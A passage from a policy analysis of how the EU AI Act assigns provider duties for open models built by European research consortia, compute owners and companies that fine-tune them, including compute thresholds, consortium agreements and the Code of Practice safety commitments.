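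| | Prelude 9B (OpenEuroLLM) | EuroLLM-22B | Apertus 1.5 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | December 2026 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Machine | Leonardo | MareNostrum 5 | Alps |
| Name on the weights | OpenEuroLLM | UTTER, a grant project | Swiss AI |
| Parameters | 9.1 billion | 22.6 billion | 70 billion |
| Text tokens | 10 trillion | 4 trillion | 17 trillion |
| Estimated compute | 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
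| Share of 10^25 | 5% | 5% | 71% |

All three models are above the indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose model, so their providers have the ordinary duties if the releases count as commercial. Apertus would need 40% more compute to reach the systemic-risk tier. The compute used for its images, audio and fine-tuning is unlikely to make up the difference, but a somewhat larger successor would reach that tier.

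### OpenEuroLLM

Charles University in Prague coordinates OpenEuroLLM through its Institute of Formal and Applied Linguistics (ÚFAL). Jan Hajič leads the project, and AMD Silo AI, a Finnish company owned by the chipmaker AMD, co-leads it. ÚFAL lists 20 partners, of which eleven are universities, research institutes or public bodies, five are companies and four are EuroHPC centres. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM* gives the budget as €37.4 million. The EU's Digital Europe programme provides part of it, and Charles University lists industry and national funders, including the Czech education ministry, as co-financers.

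The consortium released its first official model, Prelude 9B, on 3 December 2026. According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the team trained the model on 1,024 of Leonardo's GPUs and published the weights, intermediate versions, code, logs and most of the training data under the Apache 2.0 licence. It is a base model, which only continues text and has no safety training. A version that follows instructions should appear within weeks.

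The announcement attributes Prelude to "the OpenEuroLLM consortium" and names no legal person as its publisher. An earlier OpenEuroLLM page for the unfinished model lists "OpenEuroLLM" as the developer. A disclaimer on the project's website makes the consortium solely responsible for the site's contents, but EU-funded projects routinely carry such disclaimers to protect the EU, so it is weak evidence of who the provider is.

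Under the Commission's approach, Charles University is the likely provider. Its research group ÚFAL works on language technology, so the university would struggle to argue that it only managed the budget. But much of the knowledge a provider needs is elsewhere. Staff at the Dutch centre SURF have worked on pretraining, the run took place in Bologna, and several partners helped assemble the data from a range of sources. If the AI Office asked how the team filtered a particular dataset, the university would probably have to ask a partner in another country.

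The project has acted as if the Act applies to it. KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, reports that the model's page carries the summary of training data that the Act requires. Whoever completed the summary had to name a provider, because the Commission's template begins with the provider's name and contact details. Publishing the summary also makes it harder to argue later that the release was purely scientific, an argument already weak because Charles University announced the project as building models "for commercial, industrial and public services".

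According to the European Commission, the summary has to be easy to find on the provider's official website and wherever people download the model. This is trivial for a company, but a consortium's project website may disappear once nobody pays for it, and users of the model have no reason to visit the coordinator's university website. Publishing the summary on both websites would be the safe choice.

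OpenEuroLLM's next models matter more for the systemic-risk rules. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM first year progress and next steps* reported that the project had secured time on four major EuroHPC supercomputers and planned a larger model, but still needed more compute. If that model were dense and trained on the same 10 trillion tokens as Prelude, its training compute would cross 10^25 FLOP at about 167 billion parameters. The project runs for three years from early 2025, so the provider of a large model released in 2027 could still have duties years after the grant ends.

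### EuroLLM

EuroLLM is harder to define than OpenEuroLLM because it has no single grant or fixed membership. Its website lists eight members: Instituto Superior Técnico and Instituto de Telecomunicações in Portugal, the universities of Edinburgh, Paris-Saclay, Sorbonne and Amsterdam, and the companies Unbabel and Naver Labs. The same page lists two main sources of support, a Horizon Europe project on translation and transcription called UTTER and a EuroHPC grant of computing time.

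The weights are on the Hugging Face account of UTTER, which has only five members. UTTER began in October 2022 and was due to last three years, so it should already have ended when EuroLLM-22B came out under its name in December 2025.

If the Commission looked for a coordinator, it would find the University of Amsterdam, which CORDIS lists as coordinator of UTTER. But the technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) lists 13 author affiliations, and Amsterdam is not among them. The university managed the grant that the account is named after, but apparently none of the model's authors worked there. This is a strong case for an exception to the Commission's position that the coordinator is usually the provider.

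The people who built the model do not match the membership list either. CentraleSupélec's *Release of EuroLLM-22B, a large, fully open-source language model, trained in Europe* credits two doctoral students in its laboratory with designing the model or contributing to it. Artefact and Diabolocom, the companies that employed them under the French CIFRE doctoral scheme, are not members of EuroLLM. Other authors did their work at Unbabel. A provider that needed an explanation of a training choice might have to ask a former employee of another organisation.

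Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon is probably the best candidate for provider. André Martins, who supervised key developers, works there, and the institute is listed first among the report's affiliations. It could argue otherwise because the model does not carry its name. A literal reading of Article 3(3) points to UTTER, whose name is on the account that holds the weights, and through it to five members, only some of which helped build the model. The partners could remove the doubt by agreeing on a publisher and moving the weights to its account.

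None of this seems to have worried the AI Office so far. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin keeps a list of the training-data summaries it can find. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* had 80 summaries by early December 2026, along with 46 models that, in the lab's preliminary view, should have one and do not. EuroLLM is in neither group. The lab may have overlooked it or may think the release was not commercial. That view is arguable, but the project promotes its models to companies and citizens as well as researchers.

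EuroLLM's next models will have more computing time, but probably not enough to reach the systemic-risk threshold. The University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B* reports a grant of two million GPU hours on JUPITER, starting in 2026, for models that handle speech, images and video. Under the Commission's assumptions about chip speed, that is about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold. If the team builds on EuroLLM-22B, it must add the 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP already used for that model.

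### Apertus

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, lead the Swiss AI Initiative, which built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre in Lugano. The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), calls the group a "publicly funded academic consortium". When the model was first released in September 2025, Swisscom (2025), a Swiss telecoms company, announced that the developers had taken account of the AI Act's transparency duties and of Swiss data protection and copyright law.

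The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names the institute as the provider of Apertus 1.5, lists a contact address and gives 14 July 2026 as the date the model was placed on the EU market. ETH Zurich and EPFL set up the institute in 2024 as a joint venture for AI research. Unlike a grant project, it has no fixed end date.

Even this answer is not entirely clear, because AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) lists the Swiss AI Initiative, not the institute, as the provider. The difference may be only in name, but a project name and an institute can have different owners. If the institute is not a legal person, the two universities would be responsible for it. The summary would be better if it named them.

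The project's published compliance documents include the summary, a usage policy, a copyright policy that the model's page outlines, and a document on the Code of Practice. According to the summary, the institute has not signed the Code. AIAL found that the summary reports the use of web crawlers but gives no details about them.

The space for an authorised representative in the EU is also blank, which is probably correct because of the open-source exemption. A successor above 10^25 FLOP would need a representative before its release. EuroHPC consortia led from an EU country will not need one, but some have partners outside the EU. If the University of Edinburgh were chosen to publish a very large EuroLLM model, for example, the requirement would apply.

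### When a ministry is the customer

The Polish PLLuM models avoid most of these difficulties. A consortium works on behalf of the Ministry of Digital Affairs, which supervises the work and owns all the results, according to *PLLuM*, a web page by OPI PIB, one of the institutes that built the models. The consortium for the 2025 models has eight organisations, with the research institute NASK as leader, according to the Institute of Slavic Studies PAS's *Launch of the New PLLuM Language Models*.

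The Polish Ministry of Digital Affairs publishes the weights from its own account and names itself as provider in its training-data summary, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Wzór publicznego streszczenia treści treningowych dla modeli AI ogólnego przeznaczenia* (2026). NASK leads the consortium but is not the provider, because the consortium develops the models under contract for the ministry, which releases them.

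Under this arrangement, the developers give up ownership of what they make. The ministry also reported that the project's formal set-up was why it had not signed the Code of Practice. A research consortium that wants to keep its results will need another way to create a clear provider.

### Four legal forms

A consortium can settle who the provider is by having a single legal person publish its models. The four realistic options differ mainly in who bears the risk of a fine and whether the publisher will still exist in ten years.

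| Form | Provider | Whom the Commission can fine | After the grant ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One university publishes | The university | The university | It continues, but the team may leave |
| Association or foundation | The association or foundation | Its own assets, normally not its members' | It continues while somebody funds it |
| European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) | The EDIC | The EDIC, with member states' liability normally limited to their contributions | It continues while its member states want it |
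| Spin-off company | The company | The company | It continues while it has customers or investors |

One university can publish the model without the consortium setting up a new organisation. The other owners license the weights to the university, which releases the model from its own account and under its own name and credits the partners in the documentation. This is probably the best choice for a model below the systemic-risk tier, because the remaining duties are modest.

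For a larger model, the university takes on a risk that its partners helped to create. The maximum fine rises with turnover, but the Act does not explain what counts as turnover for a university. If the Commission counted total income, the 3% cap would be €24 million for a university with an income of €800 million a year. The university's lawyers will look at that maximum, although an actual fine would have to be proportionate and would require intent or negligence.

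**An association or foundation** suits groups that expect to release a series of models, because members can come and go without changing the provider. For example, AIAL lists SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, as the provider of Bielik, a family of Polish language models. An association funded by small membership fees could publish a summary of its training data, but it would have trouble paying for years of risk assessment, and a large fine could bankrupt it.

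A European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) is a legal form that a 2022 EU decision created so that member states could run digital projects together. At least three states must apply, and the Commission then establishes the EDIC as a legal person that every EU country recognises. ALT-EDIC, which covers language technology, has its seat in France and is a partner in OpenEuroLLM. Slides by Hajič link OpenEuroLLM's coordination to a related initiative worth about €80 million plus computing time.

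ALT-EDIC would be a natural provider for a large OpenEuroLLM model, since governments back it and it does not depend on one grant. An EDIC is also not an EU institution, so the question of whether the Commission or the EDPS would enforce the rules probably does not arise. ALT-EDIC would need staff who understand the model, and its member states would have to accept the risk. A new EDIC is unlikely to be ready for a training run that starts in six months, because several governments must first agree on its statutes.

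A spin-off company can hire engineers at market salaries, raise money from investors and sign contracts quickly. If somebody buys its shares, it remains the same legal person and keeps its duties. Using a company also removes any doubt about whether the release is commercial. However, investors may want to stop publishing the weights, and the company could be fined up to €15 million even with almost no revenue. If it fails, the model will remain online with no functioning provider.

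If universities finish a model before transferring it to their new company or association, the European Commission may regard the universities as the provider, because they were the first to supply it. The new body would also have trouble meeting Article 3(3), since it neither developed the model nor had others develop it. The partners can avoid both problems by setting up the new body before the main training run and having it order the work, much as the Polish ministry did. Its records should show that it supervised the project and had the right to the results.

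EuroHPC consortia have fewer practical options than the table suggests. A group planning a single modest model should use a university. A group planning a model above 10^25 FLOP needs an organisation with a permanent budget. Among publicly funded projects, ALT-EDIC looks the most promising, if its members are willing.

### What a consortium agreement can and cannot do

Partners can decide by contract who keeps the training logs, answers questions about the data or pays for outside tests, but the provider remains responsible, as in product law. The Commission is not a party to the contract, and a provider that fails to produce a document cannot defend itself by pointing to a partner's promise to keep it. DESCA provides that its terms do not limit any member's statutory liability.

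A contract can let the provider recover money from the partner at fault, but the usual terms limit the amount. The DESCA template normally caps what a member owes the others at its own share of the project's costs, except for deliberate acts and gross negligence. OpenEuroLLM's budget averages about €1.9 million for each of its 20 partners. If its agreement follows the template, Charles University could recover roughly that amount from an average partner whose ordinary carelessness had led to a fine of up to €15 million. National law may also restrict agreements to reimburse a fine.

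A consortium that plans a large model should therefore add terms that the template lacks:

- the name of the provider, agreed before pre-training starts
- the provider's right to see every partner's training, data and compute records
- the provider's control of the account from which the model is published, and of the final weights
- its right to delay or refuse a release
- a higher liability limit for breaches that expose it to a fine
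- duties to keep records and answer questions that continue after the grant ends.

The right to refuse a release is likely to cause the most argument. Partners that own part of the model will not like giving one member a veto, and a university under pressure to deliver results on time may not want to use it. Without that right, a provider could be held responsible for a release it opposed.

These terms bind only the organisations that sign them. In a project like EuroLLM, the consortium would also need commitments from non-member companies that employ some of the developers. The simplest method is to require each member to obtain a commitment from an outside developer's employer before letting that developer work on the model.

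The partners also have to find money for the years after the grant. EU grants generally cover only costs that arise during the project, plus the cost of the final report, so a university cannot charge the grant for a safety engineer who will answer the AI Office in 2030. The partners could promise the provider annual contributions, or the provider could sell support while keeping the model free.

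## Firms that pay for the compute or adapt the model

A company can invest in a publicly trained model by owning part of the supercomputer, by funding or joining the project, or by training the finished model further. A company that only owns part of the supercomputer is not the provider. A company is usually the provider if it commissions a model and releases it under its own name, or if it retrains an existing model with more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

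### Who will own the gigafactories

Public bodies own most of the EuroHPC capacity in use today. Companies will become the main owners with the AI gigafactories. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* made these possible in January 2026 by amending the JU's founding law, and it describes three roles in building and running a gigafactory.

| Role | Wording in the regulation | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | A group, or a new legal entity, with "the purpose of establishing and operating an AI gigafactory" | Finances the site and bears the running costs |
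| Coordinator | A legal entity "legally authorised to represent an AI gigafactory Consortium" | Signs the hosting agreement with the JU; must be under EU control |
| Hosting entity | A legal entity that the consortium designates "to host and operate an AI gigafactory and its services" | Runs the site |

None of the three definitions mentions developing a model. The regulation lists foundation models among the aims of the gigafactories, but only as something the sites should enable.

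Under the Commission's guidelines, a consortium's coordinator is usually the provider, but only where the consortium has a model developed for it and releases that model. Gigafactories also have a "consortium" and a "coordinator", but their coordinator represents a group that runs a data centre. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) require it to be a real leader and not, in effect, "merely an administrative intermediary", but it leads the building and operation of the site.

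The EU contributes up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure, and participating states must at least match that amount. The consortium pays for the rest. Public money can buy part of the hardware, which the JU then owns for at least five years, or it can buy computing time of equivalent value in advance. In its FAQs on the gigafactories, written before the call, EuroHPC JU expected bidders to choose between these options. Open Future, a European think tank, reports in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) that the tender provides for buying computing time. The JU will therefore be a customer of these sites, so it is even further from being a provider there than on the machines it owns.

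Open Future reports that each gigafactory should cost at least €4–5 billion. The EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget, and a further €4 billion depends on the budget after 2027. The Commission hopes for about €20 billion from private investors (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*).

The JU opened the call on 30 July 2026. Eighteen member states had signed a joint procurement agreement with it, Agence Europe reported. In November the JU extended the deadline for Lot 1 from 3 December to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). For technical reasons, it also told bidders for both lots to resubmit any bids already in its system. Bidding for Lot 2 closed on 3 December, and no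 list of bidders had appeared by 5 December.

These sites would be large enough to reach the AI Act's compute threshold for systemic risk quickly. The tender sets a minimum of 75,000 advanced chips, or 100,000 for a larger site, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. Under the Commission's assumptions about chip speed, 75,000 H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in about three days, while the whole of JUPITER would take ten. A customer renting a tenth of the site could do it in a month.

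### Why owning the site is not enough

A company that owns part of a gigafactory does not become the provider of its customers' models, because, like a hosting centre, it neither directs the training nor releases the result under its own name. The tender supports this view, since it describes customers as likely to want certainty that their "proprietary AI models remain under their exclusive control and governance".

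The Commission and the states that fund a site do not control the models either. They sit on a public governance body whose prior approval is needed for some access agreements with non-EU organisations, major changes of ownership, and significant changes in the site's strategic purpose, but not for individual models.

The tender allows global companies, including hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies), to act as anchor customers, whose early contracts help make a site viable. Open Future points out that these customers may keep operational autonomy over their capacity and the services they offer on it. If an anchor customer rents 20,000 chips and trains its own model, it is the provider once it releases that model in the EU. If it sublets the chips to a start-up that trains and releases a model, the start-up is the provider.

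Open Future also notes that these services may fall outside the gigafactory's sovereignty conditions, which protect the site from foreign control. Either way, the AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market.

Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda plan to bid together for a gigafactory with sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026). Nokia would supply the network between the sites, while Nscale and Verda would contribute platforms for training and running models. If a university consortium trained a model there, none of the five would be its provider merely because the training ran on their equipment.

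The owners could still become providers through their own projects. If Verda trained a model on the site and released it under its own name, it would be the provider, as the Barcelona centre is likely to be for its own models. The regulation requires stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest when a consortium includes suppliers of the site's technology, but it does not forbid the owners from competing with their customers.

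Publicly funded model projects may also use gigafactories for free. Article 12b(11) lets the JU run EU-wide competitions for projects that develop open frontier models and give the winners part of the EU's computing time. The models must then be "widely available" to public authorities, researchers and businesses, so a winner could hardly claim that its model existed solely for research. The arrangement closely resembles the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, and the provider is still the project that trains and releases the model.

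A project might combine free public computing time with hours that a partner company buys at the same site. The hosting entity must report to the JU by 31 January each year on how users used the EU's share of the time, but the regulation does not require that report to cover commercial hours. A provider that needs to know the project's cumulative training compute should therefore get the figures for the commercial hours from the partner that bought them.

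### When an investor becomes the provider

Companies that fund the model itself are in a different position from those that own the building. They range from a sponsor that donates computing time and receives an acknowledgement to a customer that orders a model to its own specification. The size of the payment does not determine whether a company is a provider, because the JU can pay for all of a project's compute without being one.

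| What the company does | Who releases the model | Likely provider |
|---|---|---|
| Donates computing time | The consortium | The coordinator |
| Orders a model from universities | The company, under its own name | The company |
| Helps universities train a model | The company, under its own name | The company |
| Helps universities train a model | The consortium, under a project name | The coordinator, usually |
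| Buys shares in a spin-off that trains a model | The spin-off | The spin-off |

The answer in the second row depends on whether the universities developed the model "on behalf of" the company, a phrase the Commission does not define. The strongest evidence is probably what would have happened without the company. If the universities had already designed the model and were looking for someone to pay for the chips, the project is theirs. If the company wrote the specification, can reject the result and has exclusive rights to it, the universities look like contractors.

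Many projects will fall between these cases. A bank might pay for half the compute on condition that the training data include more financial documents. That condition affects the design, but funders often attach conditions, and the universities would still decide how to build the model. The bank would come closer to being a customer if it could also decide when the model was finished and who could use it.

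### When handing over the weights counts as a release

Suppose the bank receives the finished weights in March and builds a customer-service assistant on them, while the consortium plans to publish the same weights in September. The consortium's members may assume they have until September to prepare for a provider's duties.

In paragraph 57 of its guidelines, the European Commission considers that a developer places its model on the market when it first makes the model available to a downstream actor on the EU market. The developer is then the provider of the model, and the company that builds it into a product may be the provider of the resulting AI system. On this view, the consortium places its model on the market in March, even though it has only one customer and has made no public announcement.

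The consortium can't easily argue that the handover was non-commercial, because it supplied the model to a business for use in a product, and the bank's contribution to the compute looks like payment in kind. It is much harder to decide whether a free upload by a university is commercial.

Because of the earlier date, the provider needs its copyright policy and public summary of the training data by March. It probably cannot use the open-source exemption until September, because the exemption requires publicly available weights. Until then, it would have to keep technical documentation for the authorities and give the bank the information it needs to build on the model. If training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the consortium should assess and reduce the model's risks before the bank receives it.

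Paragraph 57 cannot cover a contractor's delivery to its client, because the Commission treats the client as the provider in that case. Whether the bank ordered the model therefore decides who the provider is:

- If the universities developed it for themselves and supplied it to the bank, their coordinator is usually the provider from March.
- If they developed it on the bank's behalf, the handover is only a delivery, and the bank becomes the provider when it places the model on the market under its own name.

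Here the consortium intends to publish the model itself, so it is the more plausible provider.

**A bank that belongs to the consortium.** If the bank is a full member and owns part of the weights, it could argue that nobody supplied it with anything in March, because a supply transfers some right in the product and a co-owner may have had every such right from the start. But a model also reaches the market when its provider puts it into service as part of the provider's own system. The bank helped develop the model and would offer the assistant under its own name, so it could be the provider of both.

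Membership could therefore give the consortium more time but increase the bank's risk of taking on a model provider's duties. A bank that only wants a good assistant would do better to stay out and receive the weights as a customer. A bank that joins should have the consortium agreement name the model's provider before anyone hands over the weights.

If a developer first supplies its model to an investor outside the EU, and the investor builds it into a system and sells that system in the EU, the Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market at that point. The original developer then has the provider's duties unless it has clearly excluded the EU market. A EuroHPC consortium could hardly do that with a model that European taxpayers helped to fund.

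### When a company trains the model further

A company can also adapt the consortium's model after its release. The Commission calls such a company a downstream modifier if it is separate from the original provider and does not act on that provider's behalf. The most familiar kind of modification is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on additional data.

The Commission uses the one-third test to judge whether a modifier has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and has therefore become a provider. It chose a relative threshold rather than a fixed one because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model.

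For example, OpenEuroLLM's Prelude 9B took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A company that trained it further would become a provider after using about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 100,000 GPU hours on H100-class chips. The largest of the JU's industrial access modes starts at half that many GPU hours, so a company could plausibly reach the threshold with a single EuroHPC allocation.

Recital 109 limits an ordinary modifier's duties to the modification, so the company documents what it changed and summarises only the data it added. The original provider remains responsible for the original model.

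A modifier that does not know the original model's training compute, and cannot estimate it, has to use a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. A company adapting a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could use 3 × 10^24 FLOP before becoming a provider if it knew the original figure, but only about 3.3 × 10^22, or 90 times less, if it did not. A consortium that publishes its compute, or its parameter and token counts, therefore makes it easier for companies that build on its model to tell whether they have become providers.

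If the original model carries systemic risk and the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, the Commission presumes that the modified model carries systemic risk too. The company that modified it must notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties for such models. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen such a large change when it assessed the risks.

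### Three models with the same compute

The rules are harder to apply when the original model used just under 10^25 FLOP and a company's work brings the total above that threshold. In each of the following cases, the final total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Original compute | Added compute | Share of original | Who does the extra training | Who has the systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 37.5% | A separate company | The company |
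| 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 22% | A separate company | Nobody, under the indicative test |
| 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 22% | A company acting for the consortium | The consortium's provider |

A company that modifies the model using 37.5% of the original training compute becomes the provider of the modified model, because it has used more than a third. The original compute counts towards its total, which comes to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, so the company must also notify the Commission, possibly while it is still planning the run. The consortium remains the provider of the original model, an ordinary general-purpose model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

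It makes sense for the company to assess the systemic risks of the whole modified model, because the consortium never had to assess the original for them. The AI Office's draft guidelines of April 2025 required such a modifier to carry out a new risk assessment of the whole modified model, taking account of any available information about the original. The final guidelines do not repeat this requirement, and Recital 109 could be read as limiting the assessment to the company's own additions.

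The separate company that adds 22% to the original model's training compute stays below one third, so it is not a provider under the indicative test. The consortium is the provider only of its own model, which is below 10^25 FLOP. A model above that threshold can therefore be on the market without anyone being responsible for assessing its systemic risks.

The AI Office's draft guidelines would have prevented this. They treated a modifier as the provider of a systemic-risk model if the original and added compute together exceeded 10^25 FLOP and the modifier knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to know it. The AI Office explained that otherwise nobody would have assessed the risks. The final guidelines dropped this test without saying why. They also made the ordinary test far more lenient for large models. Under the draft, anyone who modified a model with more than about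 3 × 10^21 FLOP would have been a provider, while the final threshold for this model is roughly 900 times as high.

**The company that adds 22% for the consortium.** Paragraph 23 of the guidelines treats further development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. The company's 2 × 10^24 FLOP therefore counts towards the consortium's total, and the consortium's provider must notify the Commission. The model also loses the open-source exemption. On this reading, the version already published is an earlier stage of the same model, so the provider would also have to consider that version's risks, although it can no longer recall downloaded copies.

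The last two cases differ only in the relationship between the company and the consortium. Relevant evidence would include who asked for the extra training, who controls the resulting weights and who releases them. If the company trained the model for its own product and published the result itself, it probably acted independently. If the consortium released the improved weights under its project name, it would be hard to argue that the extra compute was somebody else's.

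### How wide the gap is

The gap affects only a narrow range of models. Let X be the original model's compute and M the compute that a separate company adds. The total passes the systemic-risk threshold if M is greater than 10^25 − X, and the company becomes a provider if M is greater than X/3. The gap therefore contains every modification for which

**10^25 − X < M ≤ X/3**

These conditions can both hold only if X is greater than 7.5 × 10^24. If X is lower, any company that takes the model past 10^25 also adds more than a third of X, so it becomes the provider.

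| Original compute (X) | Modifications in the gap (M) |
|---|---|
| 7.5 × 10^24 or less | None |
| 8 × 10^24 | Above 2.0 × 10^24, up to 2.7 × 10^24 |
| 9 × 10^24 | Above 1.0 × 10^24, up to 3.0 × 10^24 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | Above 0.1 × 10^24, up to 3.3 × 10^24 |

The Swiss model Apertus 1.5 70B, at an estimated 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, is just outside this range, although its full total may be higher. A somewhat larger European model could easily fall within it. The extra training is also manageable, since adding 2 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 1.1 million GPU hours, or 15 hours on a gigafactory with 75,000 H100s.

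A single modification in the gap can raise the total to at most about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could reasonably reply that a model slightly above the threshold is not much more dangerous than one slightly below it. But several independent companies could modify the model in turn, each adding less than a third, and the total would keep growing. The guidelines do not discuss this case.

The Commission can deal with the gap without changing the law. The one-third test is only indicative, and the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model. The Commission could decide that taking a model past the systemic-risk threshold is such a change, or restore the AI Office's condition when it next revises the guidelines. It has said that its approach to modifiers may change as technology and the market develop. A company planning such a modification should therefore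 ask the AI Office for its view before release and not treat 22% as a safe figure.

A consortium also cannot rely on the gap by stopping at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and letting a partner company finish the training. The partner would have to be separate from the provider and act independently of it, and a shared plan, shared staff or a contract between them would suggest that it does not.

A consortium can extend its partners' compute reports to cover any later training, and ask them to state whether they are training for the consortium or for themselves. It has much less control over outsiders, and may never hear about a company that downloads the weights and trains them further. The Commission expects an open-source licence to let anyone modify the model freely, so a provider that required every user to report their compute could lose the exemption.

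## What the provider must do, and which partner can do it

When a consortium trains a model, the provider rarely has everything it needs to carry out its duties. One partner may have collected the training data and another may have run the training. The hosting centre secures the supercomputer, and a company may use the finished model in a product, where any harm is most likely to appear. The table shows which partner is best placed to carry out each duty, roughly in the order the duties arise during a project.

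| Duty | Models | Who has the information or control | What else the provider needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All, except open-source models below the systemic-risk tier | Trainers | Data sources from the data team, energy use from the hosting centre |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Same | Trainers | Questions and feedback from those companies |
| Copyright policy | All | Data team | Records for every partner's datasets |
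| Training-data summary | All | Data team | Post-training and synthetic data from the trainers |
| Evaluation | Systemic-risk | Trainers | Outside evaluators and computing time |
| Risk assessment and release decision | Systemic-risk | The provider's own management | Test results from the trainers, planned uses from deploying firms |
| Safety measures | Systemic-risk | Data team and trainers before release, deploying firms afterwards | Power to delay the release |
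| Security | Systemic-risk | Hosting centre for the machine, trainers for accounts and copies | Prompt warnings from the centre |
| Incident reports | Systemic-risk | Deploying firms for harm, hosting centre for break-ins | A way for strangers to report problems |

### Documentation, copyright and training data

The European Commission's online copy of the current *Article 53* sets out the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request, and *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents. The trainers know most of this information, such as the architecture, the training method and the compute. They must also give reasons for the main design choices, and these reasons are easy to lose because the doctoral student who made a choice may have left by the time anybody asks.

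The documentation must include the model's energy consumption. Under EuroHPC JU's hosting template, centres measure the electricity used by the supercomputer, its other IT equipment and the cooling. These figures cover the whole machine, so the provider must work out its project's share. If the model's consumption is unknown, the provider may estimate it from the computing resources used.

The provider must also give a separate set of information, listed in *Annex XII*, to companies that build the model into their own systems. According to the European Commission's FAQ, it must do so without waiting for a request. Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* describes three measures that cover both sets, and the Commission offers a standard form to go with them. Each partner could fill in its own part of the form, as long as someone at the provider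 checks that the parts agree.

The copyright policy depends almost entirely on the data team. EU law lets rights holders reserve their works against text and data mining, and the provider must identify and respect these reservations, ideally when the data is collected. If a partner brings a dataset that it collected years earlier for another purpose, with no record of reservations, the provider must have it checked again or leave it out. The provider can write one policy for all its models, but the European Commission expects it to apply the policy throughout each model's life, including to data that a partner adds after release.

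The data team can also provide most of the information for the public summary of training data, which must follow the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The team may not know what data the trainers used for fine-tuning, or what data a partner company generated with its own models.

### From the framework to the release decision

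Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into ten detailed commitments. The commitments bind only providers that sign the Code, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission an adequate alternative, so the chapter is the best available guide for signatories and non-signatories.

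A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess and reduce risks, which risks it will accept, and who is responsible. It must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. If a consortium won its computing time on 1 March, and the award made it clear that the model would pass 10^25 FLOP, the provider would have to notify the Commission by 15 March. If it notified on that day, it would have to approve its Framework by 12 April, possibly before training had started. The provider would do well to write the Framework while its application for computing time was still in peer review.

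The Framework also sets points during training, such as after a certain amount of compute, when the trainers run quick automated tests. The signatory then carries out a full assessment before release.

**Identifying the risks.** Signatories must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. They must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights, and write scenarios showing how each could lead to harm. A consortium of language-technology groups may have no experts on biological weapons, although a large university may have some in another department.

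To analyse each risk, the signatory gathers existing evidence, tests the model, works out the steps by which harm could occur, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The testers must bring out the model's abilities at least as well as potential misusers could. This is especially hard for an open model, because anyone with the weights can try to train away its refusals to answer dangerous questions. The trainers should therefore test a version without those refusals.

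Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluations don't count towards the 10^25 threshold, but they use GPU hours. A team with a six-month allocation that trains until the last day will have no time left on the machine to test its model.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model. Under the Code, "independent" excludes anyone with a financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. A partner that receives its grant money through the coordinator would struggle to qualify as the coordinator's outside evaluator, so partners can help with the internal tests but are unlikely to be able to replace the external ones. If the signatory searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable, it may go ahead without outside evaluators but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

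Signatories can skip the outside evaluation if their model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or have gone through the full assessment itself. The new model must not score more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks or raise a materially different risk scenario. This could suit a European model that trails the leaders. The signatory must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, which is harder without an earlier systemic-risk model of its own, and few consortia have one. Someone else's well-documented open model might be enough, but downloadable weights alone probably would not.

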